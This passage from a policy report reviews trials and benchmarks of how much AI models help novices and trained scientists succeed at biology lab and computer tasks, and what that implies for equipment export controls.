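The trial is much more informative about how many beginners succeed with AI. The median forecaster expected 27 percent to finish, which would have been about 21 of the 77. Only four did, which gives a 95 percent interval for the true rate of about 1 to 13 percent. It is therefore very unlikely that a quarter of such beginners could have completed this work in eight weeks with AI models from mid-2025. The trial does not rule out that the models doubled a small chance of success, and most of the forecasts in the table were for roughly a doubling.

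Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86 percent probability of some benefit. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is better used to design the next trial than to claim that AI helps.

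Some results for partial progress also favour AI. On the core task with the highest completion rate, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps came in sequence, and a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead.

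*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, made the same kind of comparison but was far too small to resolve the uncertainty.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Beginners can fail because they lack manual skill or because they follow a bad plan. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the cause in chat transcripts and lab notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial. They focused on a task that participants had to plan on a computer before doing it by hand.

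The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used materials and a method that could have worked, though the original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right materials. Many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41 percent of those with a workable plan. As a share of the 56, it is only 21 percent, which had made it look as if most people failed at the manual stage.

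Better advice might not have raised everyone else's chance of success to 41 percent, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the hands-on work. But the models' wrong advice clearly explains some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions.

AI helps beginners far more when the whole task is on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), also found that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. However, the AI models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so some users evidently failed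 to get the models' best answers or to recognise them. This may have been a problem in the laboratory trial too.

### Newer models and trained users

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low because they predate the finding that newer models avoid some of the mistakes older models made.

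Trials have trouble keeping up with new AI models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of its senior authors in a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. METR also warns that a trial may understate what AI can do in practice, because users need time to learn to use a model well and developers need time to build tools around it.

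Laboratory trials of trained users are also missing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. METR explains that trials of expert teams are harder because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define. This is a serious gap for judging export controls, which mostly restrict companies, universities and military institutes that employ trained scientists.

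OpenAI describes an experiment with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio in which its GPT-5 model proposed changes, over several rounds, to make a routine laboratory procedure more efficient. The experiment had no comparison group of users without AI, so it can't show how much GPT-5 would help a trained scientist.

Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested whether AI agents could choose the next experiment from a laboratory's earlier results. The 20 tasks came from real records in drug discovery and genomics. The best two agents, based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. The researchers based the criteria on what the laboratory had decided, so a different but equally good choice might sometimes have scored poorly. Still, the result suggests that expert judgement remains scarce even where AI is good at interpreting data.

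### What a ready-made laboratory leaves out

Hong and colleagues gave all participants a working laboratory and a stock of materials. They excluded the time needed to find premises, buy equipment, get it working and obtain supplies. The trial therefore measured the effect of AI on skill when equipment was not a problem. It did not test whether a shortage of equipment would have stopped the participants, and neither did the pilot or the computer-based tests.

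The trial also left out the organisational problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in weapons programmes. Participants worked alone for a few weeks on separate tasks, some simplified, and didn't have to manage a team, combine the tasks into one project or keep their work secret. A beginner who succeeded in the trial might still be unable to run a laboratory.

Researchers could test whether equipment limits what AI adds by assigning a harmless task to one group with AI and one without, and giving half of each group only basic instruments. If AI raised the success rate by 20 percentage points in the full laboratory but by only 5 points in the basic one, that would be good evidence that equipment limits AI's benefit. If the gain were the same in both, controls on the missing instruments would probably not reduce AI's benefit for that task.

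### If AI replaces scarce skill

In the simplest case, skill and equipment are both necessary and neither can replace the other:

experiments completed = the smaller of what staff can do and what equipment allows

If a laboratory's staff can plan and carry out four experiments a week and its equipment can handle ten, an export control that cuts the equipment's capacity to five has no effect on output, because the staff still complete four. If AI then lets the same staff handle 12, the control halves the laboratory's output, from ten experiments a week to five.

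Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and researchers at MIT. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and about 41 percent reported a growing backlog of untested ideas. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent users of AI. Shortages of staff, money or samples can also hold up experiments, and equipment controls would not affect those shortages.

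AI could also reduce the need for equipment. If it improves procedures, as OpenAI reports, or helps scientists skip uninformative experiments, a laboratory can learn as much from fewer experiments. LabBench results suggest that scientists can't yet rely on AI to choose which experiments to run.

Export controls can slow biological work only if the work needs the restricted equipment. A project that collects very large amounts of cell data to train an AI model may depend on advanced cytometers, and controls on them could become more effective as AI removes other obstacles. But much biological work needs only common equipment that universities and hospitals already own. AI could make people more capable of doing that work, and the controls would not delay them.

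Equipment controls are therefore most likely to delay an organisation that has skilled people, or AI that can replace them, and needs advanced instruments that it can't get elsewhere. A large state-backed laboratory fits this description better than a small group of beginners. But the laboratory may avoid some of the delay if it can pay a contractor to make the measurements.
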